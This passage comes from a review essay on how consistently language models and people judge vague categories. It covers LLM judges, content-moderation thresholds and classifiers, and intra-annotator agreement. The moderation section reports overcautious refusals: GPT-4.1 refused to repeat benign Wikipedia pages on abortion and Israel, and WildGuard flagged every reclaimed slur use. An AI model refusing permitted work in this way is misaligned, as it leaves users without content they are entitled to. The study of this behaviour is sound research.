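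Setting the temperature to 0, which turns sampling off, hides near-ties. A model that gives "explicit" a probability of 0.51 will then output "explicit" nearly every time, just like a model that gives it 0.99, even though the scene is still borderline for the first model. This is a better reason for caution than the one Haldar and Hockenmaier give, which is that turning sampling off lowered their judges' accuracy against human labels on the summary task. The drop from an average single run was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

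### Rounding differences at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the random seed should make no difference, so Larsen checked whether the five responses at this setting were identical. They matched character for character on 73.4% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probable cause is the batch-dependent rounding described earlier for commercial servers. Larsen ran the models without the software settings that would have forced identical arithmetic.

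Most of these differences did not change the decision. Among requests whose responses varied in wording, the label changed for about one in five with Llama and one in ten with Qwen, and some of those changes came from the labeller rather than the model. Once a rounding difference changes one token, every later token can change too, but a model that is very likely to refuse will usually still refuse, in different words.

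### Rewording the item

Rewording a prompt can change verdicts that barely change when the same prompt is repeated. Rhodes's rule-sorting experiment, described earlier, is the clearest example. A condition such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months" needs only a fixed check, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgment. The conditions came from sources including the EU's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which regulates American brokers) and the rulebook of an AI agent that handles credit. Four models labelled every condition at temperature 0. Rhodes called a condition borderline if the models disagreed about it and clear if they all agreed.

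Rhodes used a fixed template that put neutral phrasing around each condition, as well as paraphrases written by a model outside the panel, which also checked that the meaning stayed the same. The table shows how often each model contradicted itself across the versions.

| Model | Template, borderline | Template, clear | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
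| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

Only Claude Opus changed its verdict far more often on borderline conditions than on clear ones under both methods. GPT-4o did so only under the template, and Sonnet only under paraphrasing. Llama changed its verdict more often on clear conditions under the template, and its gap under paraphrasing is too small to mean much with only 48 clear conditions. Rhodes suggests that GPT-4o looked steady under paraphrasing because it gave the same answer, "needs judgment", to almost everything.

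Repeating the original wording had a much smaller effect. Months later, Rhodes ran the same instructions on the same conditions and got the same label 97.2% of the time from GPT-4o, 99.0% from Opus and 99.4% from Llama. Those figures include clear conditions, so they can't be compared directly with the borderline column. But even if every label that GPT-4o changed had been on a borderline condition, fewer than 10% of the borderline conditions would have changed, against 44% under the template. The 44% counts a change on any of several rewordings, which allow more chances for a change than one repeat, and that probably explains some of the gap but hardly all of it.

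Rewording the instructions also changed models' verdicts. When Rhodes restated the definition of "needs judgment" as a procedure without changing the criterion, individual models changed between 6.6% and 16.3% of their labels.

### Translations and changes of tone

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested translation, a looser kind of rewording. Six judge models answered yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether a response was safe, was helpful or gave enough warnings. 300 of the responses dealt with advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 answered requests about violence and other overt harms. The researchers translated each response into five languages and compared each judge's verdicts across the six versions.

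They conclude that judges are more reliable on violence than on advice. For the question "is the response safe?", alpha was higher on violence for all five judges that had a defined alpha on both sets. But raw agreement was higher on advice for four of the six judges. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, agreed with itself across languages 98.1% of the time on advice and 97.4% on violence, but its alpha was 0.51 on advice and 0.79 on violence. The measures differ because most judges called nearly all the advice safe, and lopsided labels lower alpha. The result is therefore weak evidence that the vaguer category produces more flips. It may only show that few advice responses came near most judges' thresholds.

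GPT-4o-mini also wrote ten variants of each advice response. The judges' safety verdicts on these matched from 78% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 99% (GPT-4o-mini). Some variants made the response more enthusiastic or more cautious, and more cautious financial advice may be safer, so a judge that changed its verdict could have been right. The study also didn't test the judges on repeats of identical text, and they ran at their default temperatures, so some of the changes may have been random.

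Some individual verdicts changed in less excusable ways. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too. The same judge sometimes took "culturally sensitive" to mean that the response mentioned the user's culture and sometimes that it avoided stereotypes. That looks like a change of criterion, although the evidence comes from reading a sample of verdicts, not from a count.

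### Steady answers to vague words

A vague word does not always produce varied answers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of working time a team spends on innovation. Each prompt described the increase with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", which the model had to turn into a number. Tabach ran each combination of word and starting share 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7.

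When the prompt gave no starting share, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced exactly 50% on every run at temperature 0. Four of the ten words, mostly from the middle of the range, produced more than one number. When the prompt gave a starting share, 24% of the combinations produced more than one number at temperature 0, and 69% did at temperature 0.7.

The largest changes in behavior came from changing a word in the prompt. With innovation already at 89%, Haiku raised the share slightly on all 30 runs for the weaker words. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it made no change on any run, usually explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%. It also left the share unchanged on 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically", but on only two for "drastically", and otherwise raised it towards the limit. Testing a single prompt would have made the model look very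 steady, and would not have shown that replacing "dramatically" with its near-synonym "drastically" reversed what it did.

This experiment tested only one model choosing amounts, with no human comparison, so it gives little evidence of how often models change their verdict on whether a word like "explicit" applies.

### Order

The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect its verdict as much as their content does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 pairs, but notes that the model may partly have been favouring answers from models in its own family.

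The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so its flip rates reflect order effects as well as sampling. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly predictable, but after shuffling it would seem to choose each answer half the time. Order may therefore also explain some of the flips that remained at temperature 0, which the study attributes to numerical differences.

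Even when a model judges a single item, the parts of the question can be reordered. In one of their rewordings of safety policies, Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the front. For three of the four main judges, this caused more excess flips than changing the sentence structure or replacing words with synonyms. The largest excess from any rewording that kept the policy's meaning was 9.1 percentage points.

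### New versions of a model

Replacing a model with its successor can change scores by more than they vary between repeated runs of the same model. In Sunkavalli's audit, the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, about three times the standard deviation between repeats. The smallest of the five version changes lowered it by 19. Averaging several runs does not correct such a shift, because every run moves in the same direction. In Rhodes's repeat months later, the only model whose labels did not reproduce was Sonnet, which its provider had upgraded in the meantime.

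### How much of this applies to current models?

Most of the detailed evidence covers small or older models. Larsen tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, Haldar and Hockenmaier tested only open models, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* used two inexpensive models from one company. Rhodes's panel predates the widespread availability of models trained to reason at length, so the gap between 44% and 7% may not hold for newer models.

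Newer models still change their verdicts on identical questions. In the persuasion study described earlier, GPT-5.5 had a flip rate of about 10% over three runs. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), language models judging safety, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their verdicts on 4.0% to 8.6% of cases when given the same cases again.

There is less evidence about how rewording affects the newest models, but it is more encouraging. Weng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the four smaller judges, and rewordings that kept the policy's meaning caused no more flips in GPT-5.6 Sol than identical reruns did. But 31% of its flips under those rewordings were on records that the human labels marked as clear, so borderline cases cannot account for all of the remaining instability.

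## What happens in content moderation, where a vague word becomes a threshold?

On a social network, a judgment about whether a vague word applies to a post can decide whether other people see it. Platforms automate these judgments in two main ways. In one, a classifier gives the post a score, and the platform acts if the score reaches a threshold the operator chose. In the other, a language model reads the platform's written policy and the post, then picks a label.

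Two very similar posts can get different verdicts. The verdict may depend on the run, the version of the model, or which model the platform uses. Only variation between runs of the same model is self-disagreement, but a user whose post was removed can't tell which of these caused it.

### A score and a cut

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes the labels that its moderation service puts on posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) audited about 10.6 million of them from 2025. For images, Bluesky uses a commercial classifier called Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for more than a hundred visual categories. A program called Automod compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. In Automod's published code, for example, a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the label "porn", and a score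 of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers "self-harm" (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). Half of all "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post.

If the score and the cut both stay fixed, the verdict never changes on a repeat. An image that scores 0.89 for sexual activity escapes the rule every time, exactly like one that scores 0.10. The cut makes a vague word precise, but only because somebody picked a number. (Nor does a score of 0.89 necessarily mean that 89% of such images are pornographic.)

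The verdict can still change when the image stays the same or nearly the same. If the threshold is 0.90, cropping a photo might remove its label by lowering its score from 0.91 to 0.89. A new version of the classifier might do the same to the uncropped photo. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.85, every image scoring between the two thresholds gains a label, even though its score has not changed.

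To find posts that this system had missed, Singh and colleagues took 336 posts with automated labels and searched a pool of 40 million for the unlabelled post most similar to each. When they ran these lookalikes through Hive and Automod, Automod flagged 47. Two annotators judged 36 of the remaining 289 to be unsafe. In 22 of the 36, a relevant score fell between 0.55 and the cut. In the other 14, no score that Automod uses came close to its cut, but categories that it ignores, such as "general suggestive", scored at least 0.80. Lower cuts would catch more posts like the 22, along with some harmless ones, but would not catch the other 14, which need a different criterion. Most of the lookalikes were harmless, so a post can closely resemble an unsafe one and still deserve a different verdict.

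The researchers also reran the 336 labelled posts, and Automod reproduced the flag on 311 of them. The other 25 are not evidence of self-disagreement, because the rerun probably compared two versions of the system. The researchers had access only to version 3 of Hive's interface, while business customers can use version 2, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since it published the code in 2024.

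Bluesky uses these cutoffs mainly for sexual and graphic images. It leaves "rude" and "intolerant" to human moderators, who apply those labels after a median of 8 and 13 days, respectively. In a sample of labelled posts, Singh and colleagues' annotators judged all 111 "porn" posts unsafe, but only 51% of the "rude" ones. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, which the annotators read without the rest of the conversation, so missing context explains some of the gap.

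### Boundaries that move with the group named

A fixed threshold treats posts with equal scores the same way, but a post's score may depend on who it is about. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested this by putting each of 125 groups into the same 7,668 hateful sentences, such as "All [group] are criminals". Seven systems scored the sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

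The OpenAI and Mistral services appeared to use fixed thresholds, which the researchers inferred from the data to be 0.40 and 0.629. OpenAI's scores averaged 0.81 for sentences about Christians and 0.42 for the same sentences about "woke people". With a threshold of 0.40, replacing one group's name with the other's could easily change the verdict on a sentence.

The general models gave each sentence a rating and a separate yes-or-no flag. For each group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted an S-shaped curve to find the boundary, the rating at which a model was 50% likely to flag a sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Large's boundary was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and around 0.5 for Asians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing some slurs, so their boundaries for those slurs were effectively zero. The same rating could therefore lead to a flag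 for one group but not for another.

Fasching and Lelkes see possible bias in this, but the boundary might also move because a model applies a second criterion. Many definitions of hate speech cover only protected characteristics, such as race and religion. The prompt gave no definition, so a model might have rated how hostile a sentence was and then flagged it partly based on whether the group was protected. That could justify treating "woke people" differently from Christians, but it would not explain a difference between Christians and Asians, since religion and race are both protected.

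These results compare groups and models, so they don't measure self-disagreement. In a smaller test that did, the four general models judged 1,000 sentences ten times under each of ten prompts. Each model's alpha was above 0.9, which for yes-or-no verdicts means that fewer than 5% of pairs of verdicts on the same sentence differed. Agreement between models was much lower. The paper also describes OpenAI's service as inconsistent because its scores vary widely, but that variation is between different sentences, which a good classifier should score differently. Mistral's service looks consistent by the same measure largely because it scored almost every hateful sentence near the maximum.

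Some of the differences between models came from different criteria for what counts as hateful. For positive sentences that contained slurs against Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude treated the slur itself as hateful, while OpenAI's service seemed to go by the sentiment of the whole sentence.

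### Two models, one policy

Replacing the classifier with a language model removes the numerical cutoff, but the model still has to decide where each label begins to apply. Majumdar and colleagues gave several vision-language models a policy of about 3,000 words based on Bluesky's rules. They compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 most closely, on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled.

The two models usually chose the same label. Their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but is less affected than kappa when some labels are much more common than others. But posts that Gemma labeled "sexual" were often labeled "porn" by Qwen, and posts that Gemma labeled "rude" often got no label from Qwen.

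The policy allowed this because it listed bare buttocks under both "porn" and "nudity", so a model had to judge whether an image was meant to be sexual, as with the nude model in the life-drawing class. The overlap may not be Bluesky's fault, since the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft the detailed rules from Hive's documentation.

After each verdict, the researchers asked the model to quote the rules behind it. The rules the two models cited most often were similar when they agreed on a label (a rank correlation of 0.82) and less similar when they disagreed (0.58). In disputes over adult content, Gemma tended to quote the rules for "sexual" and Qwen those for "porn". When they disagreed about rudeness, Gemma quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen quoted the exceptions, which allow crude language that attacks nobody. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models interpret the same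 policy differently. The citations are weak evidence for this, though it may be right, because a model that has just answered "porn" is unlikely to cite the rule for "sexual". Asking for the relevant rules before the verdict would be a better test.

Two of the researchers then reviewed the disputed posts and chose the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. They agreed only weakly on these posts, with a kappa of 0.27, whereas the team's kappa was 0.81 when it labelled the whole collection of 4,000 posts. Where Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, so Qwen probably applied the "porn" label too readily. Where the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, the reviewers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, which makes those posts much better candidates for real borderline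 cases.

The study measured disagreement between models. Each model judged each post only once under each version of the policy, at temperature 0, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements would have disappeared or reversed on a second run. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to interpretation rather than random variation, but they would need repeated runs to show this.

They came closest to testing a model against itself when they gave it four versions of the policy, some more complete than others. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemma's decision to flag or not flag changed between versions for 5% of posts, and Qwen's for 4%. Both shares are larger than the 2.7% of those posts that human annotators found unsafe. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the longer versions contained information that the shorter ones lacked.

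### Steady verdicts on reclaimed slurs

A model can also apply a threshold consistently that the people affected would reject. Some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them, and their members use these words with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can tell this use from an insult. They took 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each judged by at least five members of the targeted community, and compared the majority judgment with the verdicts of eight language models and Perspective API. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

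Most of the systems' disagreement with the community seems to have been stable. Chance and Chang ran each post three times, and the models that gave reasons wrote nearly the same ones each time. This is indirect evidence, since similar reasons don't measure how often the decisions changed between runs.

Some of the models' disagreement with the annotators came from the design of the test. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted any flag from it as "derogatory". A second prompt added the missing assumption, along with definitions. It brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away.

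ShieldGemma, another of the eight, takes a written policy and a post and returns the probability that the post violates the policy. The researchers set the threshold at 0.5. When they added a statement that reclaimed use is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This had much the same effect as raising the threshold, in that more reclaimed posts got through, at the risk of letting more insults through too.

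Chance and Chang conclude that what happens to a reclaimed post depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which company's system the platform uses. This matters especially now because Perspective API is closing and the platforms that relied on it have to choose a replacement. A platform that switches systems could start removing posts it used to allow, even if its rules don't change.

### The same pages, weeks apart

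A platform's verdicts can also change when it keeps the same supplier. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages repeatedly between July and September 2025. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of each page and counted refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows each system's average rate of refusals or flags, and the share of pages on which its verdict changed at least once.

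| System | Refused or flagged | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.4% | 2.95% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek (Chinese) | 2.7% | 0.10% |

For all three OpenAI systems, the number of pages whose verdict changed was higher than the average number refused or flagged. DeepSeek refused almost exactly the same pages each time, often with an error code, which may mean that a separate filter stopped the request. The changes in OpenAI's moderation service probably come from a switch between versions, because the researchers' data include an older version and they found that the service's results stayed constant between updates.

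For the chatbots, the last column mixes self-disagreement with changes to the model. Each page normally got one request per round, so the verdict on a page that GPT-4.1 refused half the time would often change between rounds even if OpenAI changed nothing. The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is easier to interpret, since OpenAI had announced that the newer model would refuse less.

Repeating the requests helps to separate the two. In September, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more pages about abortion, so Dai and colleagues sent it four pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, so the single requests did not reveal that it was clearly unstable on that page. At a refusal rate of 75%,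 two runs would differ 38% of the time.

"Abortion" had only recently started to draw refusals from GPT-4.1, after two earlier rounds without one. If the model had been refusing 88% of the time all along, the chance of two such rounds would have been only about 1%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked the page after noticing that its verdict had changed. They conclude that refusals probably did rise, but 100 repeats from before September would have made the case much stronger.

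Other changes are harder to judge. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure, but each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four pages. The study is also only a rough guide to moderation, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from removing someone's post, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text.

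### Two users, two verdicts

Suppose two people post nearly identical photos and only one gets the label "porn". If the platform uses a fixed cutoff, such as 0.90, one photo may have scored 0.91 and the other 0.89. Posting the second photo again would give the same result, and the operator can explain the difference, though the explanation will sound petty. Any cutoff will separate some pair like this. Sending every score between 0.80 and 0.95 to a human moderator would help with this pair, but similar photos on either side of 0.80 or 0.95 would then be handled differently.

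If a platform uses a language model that disagrees with itself, two users who post the same photo can get different verdicts. If the model calls the photo "porn" half the time, there is an even chance of this happening. The operator then can't give a reason that applies to one user and not the other, whatever the law says about treating like cases alike. A user may also get a better verdict by posting the photo again.

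If the model changed between the two posts, the operator can at least say when it changed, and could run the older photo through the new version. If the photos appeared on different platforms, no single operator treated the users unequally, and one platform may have stricter rules. If two posts differ only in the group they name, the operator can swap the names and check whether the verdicts swap too.

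To find out which of these happened, an investigator would need the model version, the wording of the policy, and any score and threshold behind each verdict, and would have to run both posts several times. Bluesky is unusually open, but its public record gives the label and the time without the score, so Singh and colleagues had to rerun the classifier to estimate how close the missed posts had come to the threshold.

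## Do people change their verdicts too, and on the same cases?

People also change their verdicts on vague categories. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people which items on a list belonged to categories such as "fish" and "sports", and asked them again a month later. According to Verheyen and colleagues, people changed 12% of their answers, and 17% of answers differed from the majority's. When Hampton, Dubois and Yeh replicated the experiment in 2006, the figures were 10% and 19%.

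Together, the two 1978 figures suggest that people differ from each other in a lasting way. If everyone had the same probability of calling chess a sport and answered independently each time, one person's two answers would differ with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers to the item that were in the minority. The same formula applies to two runs of a model. Since q averaged 17% across items, people would have changed between 17% and 28% of their answers, depending on how the minority answers were spread across items, but they changed only 12%. Memory could explain part of the gap, if some people recalled their first answers and repeated them.

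### The same 132 questions, twice

To study what underlies a change in a person's answer, Verheyen and colleagues gave 60 first-year psychology students in Leuven the same 132 questions about membership in six categories, in two sessions about a month apart. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were defined by a purpose (things to save from a burning house, ways of getting from Brussels to London, and hunting weapons). Each list had some clear members and clear non-members, but most items were borderline. Students could answer yes, no or "unknown", which was for items they did not know or found ambiguous.

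On average, students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every student changed at least one answer about tools. At least one student changed their answer on all but eight of the 132 items. Those eight were all clear members of their categories: goldfish and trout as fish, skiing, swimming and tennis as sports, an axe and a hammer as tools, and people as things to rescue from a fire.

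That doesn't make the other 124 items borderline. If each student had just a 2% chance of changing an answer through carelessness, at least one of the 60 would do so on about 70% of items.

These rates are higher than the 1% to 10% that recent models showed when asked an identical question two or three times. But the students had a month to change their minds, most of their items were borderline, and the researchers counted a move between "yes" and "unknown" as a change. A high rate of change also doesn't by itself show vagueness. In the Dutch-word test by Diependaele and colleagues, people changed about 17% of their answers too.

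### A new threshold or a new criterion?

Verheyen and colleagues fitted an extended version of the S-shaped response curve described earlier to find out whether the students had changed their threshold or their criterion. For each category, their model sorts people into two groups, each with its own positions for the items. People in the same group rank the items in the same order, but each person has their own threshold. A student who becomes stricter about sports therefore stays in the same group, while one who starts judging by competition instead of effort moves to the other.

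The researchers added answers from about 250 students in earlier studies to estimate the positions reliably. They then entered each student's two sessions as if they came from two different people, and checked whether both sessions fell into the same group.

For at least one category, 73% of the students fell into different groups in the two sessions. Among students who changed at least one answer in a category, the share who switched groups ranged from 12% for transport to 28% for tools. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people have several meanings of a word available and do not always retrieve the same one. Someone might think of fish as a zoological class in one session and as seafood in the next. For transport to London, they might think of speed on one occasion and comfort on another.

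The 73% is the share of students who switched groups at least once across six categories. Switches occurred in 67 of the 360 combinations of student and category, or 19%. If every student had that chance of switching in each category, about 71% would switch at least once. The 73% also doesn't measure how many of the changed answers a new criterion explains, because students who stayed in one group changed answers too.

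The researchers acknowledge that their figure probably overstates how common such switches are, because they chose categories in which earlier work had already found two groups of people. Some students could also have switched groups by chance, since each placement rests on only 20 or 24 answers. But students who switched tended to fit one group clearly in the first session and the other clearly in the second. Simulating students who never change their criterion would show how many switches to expect from chance alone. Still, the result is good evidence that a shifting threshold does not explain all of people's changes.

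The same analysis would not directly apply to a model that judges each item in a separate call. A student answers the whole list in one sitting, so a criterion that comes to mind at the start can guide all 24 answers. But the model could change its criterion from one item to the next.

### Disagreement between people is a different quantity

People who build machine learning datasets usually ask several annotators to label each item once, then measure how far they agree. This doesn't show whether each annotator would give the same item the same label again.

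Let P be the probability that a particular person calls a scene explicit, and let m be the average of P over a large group. Two people picked at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2P(1 − P). The two are related as follows:

$$2m(1-m) = \text{mean of } 2P(1-P) + 2\,\text{Var}(P)$$

Disagreement between people is therefore the average self-disagreement plus twice the variance of P across people. Suppose half the labels on the seventh rung of the film ladder are "explicit". We can't tell from a single round of labels whether everyone has P = 0.5 and would change their answer half the time, or whether half the group always says "explicit" and the other half never does, so that nobody would ever change.

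People can disagree about how to categorise something without vagueness being the cause. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind person who consistently and without doubt puts a light in a different colour category from most people. They argue that a person changing their own verdict is a more direct sign of an unsettled category, because differences in background cannot explain the change.

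### Variation and error

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the two views cannot both hold. In one of her examples, someone asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent", which one annotator could reasonably label a yes and another a no. Dataset builders usually treat the majority's label as correct. This makes sense when labeling whether a picture contains a bird, but much less when labeling whether a comment is toxic.

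Telling variation from error is difficult. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. They then reviewed their own labels and each other's. The 500 items had divided earlier annotators, so one would expect plenty of reasonable variation. Yet annotators identified errors of their own on 188 items (37.6%), and their colleagues rejected labels on 258. Some of those labels may not have been mistakes, because a person who rejects their own earlier label on a borderline item may have changed their mind, and might change it back a month later.

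Lasting differences between annotators can also cause more disagreement than difficult items do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the two statistically. In a case study where annotators evaluated other people's labels, most of the disagreement came from stable tendencies, such as how strict each annotator was, and from consistent patterns of agreement between particular annotators. This corresponds to a large variance of P in the equation above.

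People, like models, can give different verdicts when a question changes its form but hardly its content. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less willing to say that the outfit broke the rule than that it had the features the rule prohibits, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. A librarian might similarly agree that a novel describes a sex act but hesitate to say that it breaks a law against books that do.

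### How steady are annotators?

Researchers call the consistency of one person's repeated labels intra-annotator agreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, systematically reviewed language processing research and found that studies rarely report it. They recommend measuring it alongside agreement between annotators, to check quality and help explain why labels vary. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, argue that hate speech labels depend on emotional and moral reactions and that people's judgments are rarely consistent over time, although most work in the field assumes that an annotator's labels will stay the same.

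*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) measured how consistently a person and several models judged the same material when they repeated a task. One expert reader and three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and each model did it ten times.

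The person was much less consistent than the models in assigning labels. Kappa between the person's attempts ranged from 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the myth, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. Lack of practice can't explain this, because the person had invented the labelling scheme. The person was more consistent about where one segment ended and the next began, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73.

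Many of the person's changes seem to come from shifting the boundary between stages of the story. In *Inanna's Descent*, there were 30 cases where the person started a stage exactly one step earlier or later in one attempt than in another, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A passage near the end of "contact" on one reading could therefore fall under the next stage on another. Shvets designed the test after noticing this pattern in the data, so the result needs checking with other readers.

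The experiment tested only one person, so it can't show that people in general are less steady than models. The models also had an advantage, because they made their attempts close together, while the person had months to forget the earlier readings. But a longer gap would probably not have changed the models' answers much. When Rhodes repeated the rule-sorting experiment months later, the models that had not been upgraded gave the same label at least 97% of the time.

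### Filtering out people's inconsistency

If annotators sometimes contradict themselves, some of the apparent disagreement between them is noise. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to remove this noise. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. They then estimate the probability that any given label differs from the annotator's primary label. Many datasets repeat questions to check whether annotators are paying attention, and the probability can be estimated directly from those repeats. For other datasets, they approximate it from patterns in the table of items and labels.

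This probability, f, is lower than the rate at which people change their answers, because a departure in either of the two answers can produce a change. If f were the same for every item, the 12% rate of change in the 1978 experiment would imply an f of about 6%.

Even a small f can make a clear item look contested. If five annotators all lean the same way on a comment, and each has a 6.4% chance of giving the other label, there is a 28% chance that at least one will appear to dissent.

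After removing this noise, Gordon and colleagues compared a classifier's verdicts with each annotator's primary label instead of the majority vote. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Developers had reported scores of up to 0.95 for detecting toxic comments, but under the new comparison even a perfect predictor of the majority label scored only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks like recognising objects in pictures.

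The low score suggests that much of the disagreement about toxicity reflects lasting differences between people, but it may overstate those differences. If the repeated questions came soon after the originals, annotators could have remembered their answers, and the estimate of noise would be too low. The method would then count some inconsistency that appears only after a few weeks as a lasting difference.

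The method also works poorly for borderline cases. A person who calls a scene explicit half the time has no primary label, and one who judges by nudity this month and by sexual purpose the next is changing criteria, not making random errors around a single opinion. Filtering out these changes is reasonable when estimating how many users would object to a verdict, but it removes part of the evidence needed to study vagueness.

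### Where judgments of harm divide people

"Harmful" is one of the vague words that matter most for AI systems. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied where people disagree about it in *PLURIHARMS*, using something like the film ladder. They started with 5,692 requests that someone might make to a chatbot and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range, and had one hundred Americans rate how harmful each was from 0 to 100.

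Ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most about levels 0.4 to 0.8, the middle and upper-middle of the scale. They were divided, for example, over a request to name the objects that academic papers mention most often in cases of self-harm.

Some of this concentration comes from the scale itself, because individual ratings can't be very spread out when their average is close to 0 or 100. Disagreement in ratings also differs from disagreement in verdicts. With a threshold of 50, two people who rate a request 45 and 55 would reach opposite verdicts, while two who rate it 60 and 95 would both call it harmful.

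Each person rated each request only once, so we can't directly measure how much of the disagreement came from people being inconsistent with themselves. Indirect evidence suggests that some of it came from lasting differences between people. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.254 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If the person's ratings differed from the group's only by chance, they would not have made the predictions more accurate.

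The improvement could come from differences in threshold, criterion or both. Some people may give higher ratings to everything, and people with more experience of online toxicity did tend to rate requests as more harmful. Li and colleagues also found that people weighed types of harm differently. For example, the effect of harm to children on a rating varied with the rater's politics and ethnicity. These effects were small, but they are closer to a difference in criterion because they can change how people rank requests.

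### Do models and people divide over the same texts?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared people and models on tasks from 14 political science studies. Each task was to decide whether a text fell under some concept, such as moral rhetoric, gun control or climate security. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers, who are PhD students in political science, labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions (the "codebook"). The researchers had no practice with the codebooks and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no more information than the models had.

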